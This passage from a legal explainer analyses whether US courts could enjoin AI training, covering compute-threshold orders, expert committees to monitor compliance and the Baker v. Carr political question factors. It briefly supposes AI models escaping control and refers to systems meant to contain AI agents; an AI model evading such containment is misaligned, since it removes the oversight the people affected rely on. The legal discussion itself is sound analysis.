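| None | 18.3% |
| Six months | 17.5% |
| Two years | 14.9% |
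| Five years | 9.6% |

Even the six-month delay lowers her risk by about 0.8 percentage points. Developers might also use the time to make their models safer, which would reduce the 2%. But a judge would first have to believe the 2% figure and that the order would cause the delay.

**A judge must be able to write the order precisely.** Rule 65 requires an injunction to describe "in reasonable detail" what it forbids or requires. Under *Taggart v. Lorenzen* (2019), a judge should not hold someone in contempt if there is a fair ground of doubt about whether the conduct was wrong. A company could therefore use the ambiguity in a vague order to avoid contempt.

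The clearest order would be a limit on the computing power used to train a model. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a judge could use the same threshold. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and runs them at 40% of capacity. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, so they reach the limit in about 29 days. An expert could check the total from the company's records. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with less of it.

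An order tailored more closely to the danger would be harder to write. The nonprofits in San Francisco want to ban systems "more capable" than each company's current best, but a new model may be better at programming and worse at something else. The eight states want self-improving models to be aligned with human values, a condition that is vaguer still. An order to write a plan would clearly specify the document the government must produce, but not how much risk the plan must remove.

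A court could appoint technical experts to monitor compliance with its order, as courts have done with software companies. Under a 2002 judgment in the government's antitrust case against Microsoft, a committee of three experts had access to the company's source code and helped to monitor its compliance until 2011. In 2025, Judge Amit Mehta set up a technical committee in the case over Google's search monopoly, although he wrote that predicting the future was "not exactly a judge's forte". A similar committee could count the operations in an AI training run or inspect the systems meant to contain AI agents.

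An order that stops specific conduct by a private company is much more ordinary than the plan sought in *Juliana*. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the closure of the Wilsonville landfill without having to oversee waste disposal nationwide. A judge who stopped an AI training run would not be telling Congress or the President what to do, and would supervise a few companies rather than every federal energy decision.

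An order would be harder to supervise if it let the company resume once it showed that its model was safe. AI researchers have no accepted way to measure whether a model will escape control, so the judge would have to choose between rival experts whenever a new model was ready. The court would in effect be doing the work of a licensing agency without the staff for it. A state judge in San Francisco would not have to apply Article III, but could abstain because of the same difficulty in supervising the order.

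A national plan would be the hardest of the three orders to supervise, unless Congress had required one. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), the Supreme Court held that a judge can make an agency take a specific step that the law requires, but cannot take over the agency's general management of a problem. If Congress told the Commerce Department to publish an AI safety plan by a certain date, a judge could enforce that deadline.

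### The political question factors

In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), Tennessee voters complained that the state had not redrawn its legislative districts since 1901, so votes in its growing cities counted for much less than votes in the countryside. They could hardly fix this through elections, because the districts themselves gave rural voters control. The Supreme Court let their case go ahead and listed six signs that an issue belongs to the elected branches. Each would affect an AI suit differently:

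1. **The Constitution gives the issue to another branch.** It does not mention AI, but this factor would weigh against an order to negotiate a treaty or to change how the military uses a model.
2. **Judges have no manageable standards for resolving it.** Negligence and nuisance law give a judge some standards for a company's conduct. No law says how much catastrophic risk a national plan may leave in place.
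3. **A court cannot decide without first making a policy choice that is not for judges.** This is the AI companies' best argument, though the resident can answer that negligence cases always involve weighing risks against benefits.
4. **A ruling would show a lack of respect for the other branches.** An order to rewrite federal AI policy might do so. An order against a company usually would not, even if the President opposed it.
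5. **There is an unusual need to stick to a political decision already made.** This might apply if the military were relying on the model during a war.
6. **Different branches might embarrass the country by giving different answers.** The government could raise this if a judge stopped American developers while diplomats were negotiating limits with China.

The first two usually matter most, according to an earlier Ninth Circuit decision that Staton quoted, but any one can be enough if it is strong. She found that none of them kept the climate case out of court. She also thought the majority, despite its footnote, had blurred the line between redressability and the political question doctrine by relying on *Rucho v. Common Cause* (2019). There, the Supreme Court held that federal judges have no manageable standard for deciding when politicians have drawn electoral districts too unfairly.

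Private companies can use the doctrine too. In *Corrie v. Caterpillar* (2007), the family of Rachel Corrie, an American activist, sued the maker of the Israeli military bulldozer that killed her. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the case because the US government had paid for the bulldozers as military aid, so ruling against Caterpillar would have required the court to judge that decision. An AI company could make the same argument if the resident tried to shut down a model that the Pentagon had bought. The argument would be weaker if she challenged only the training of a new model that the government had neither ordered nor paid for.
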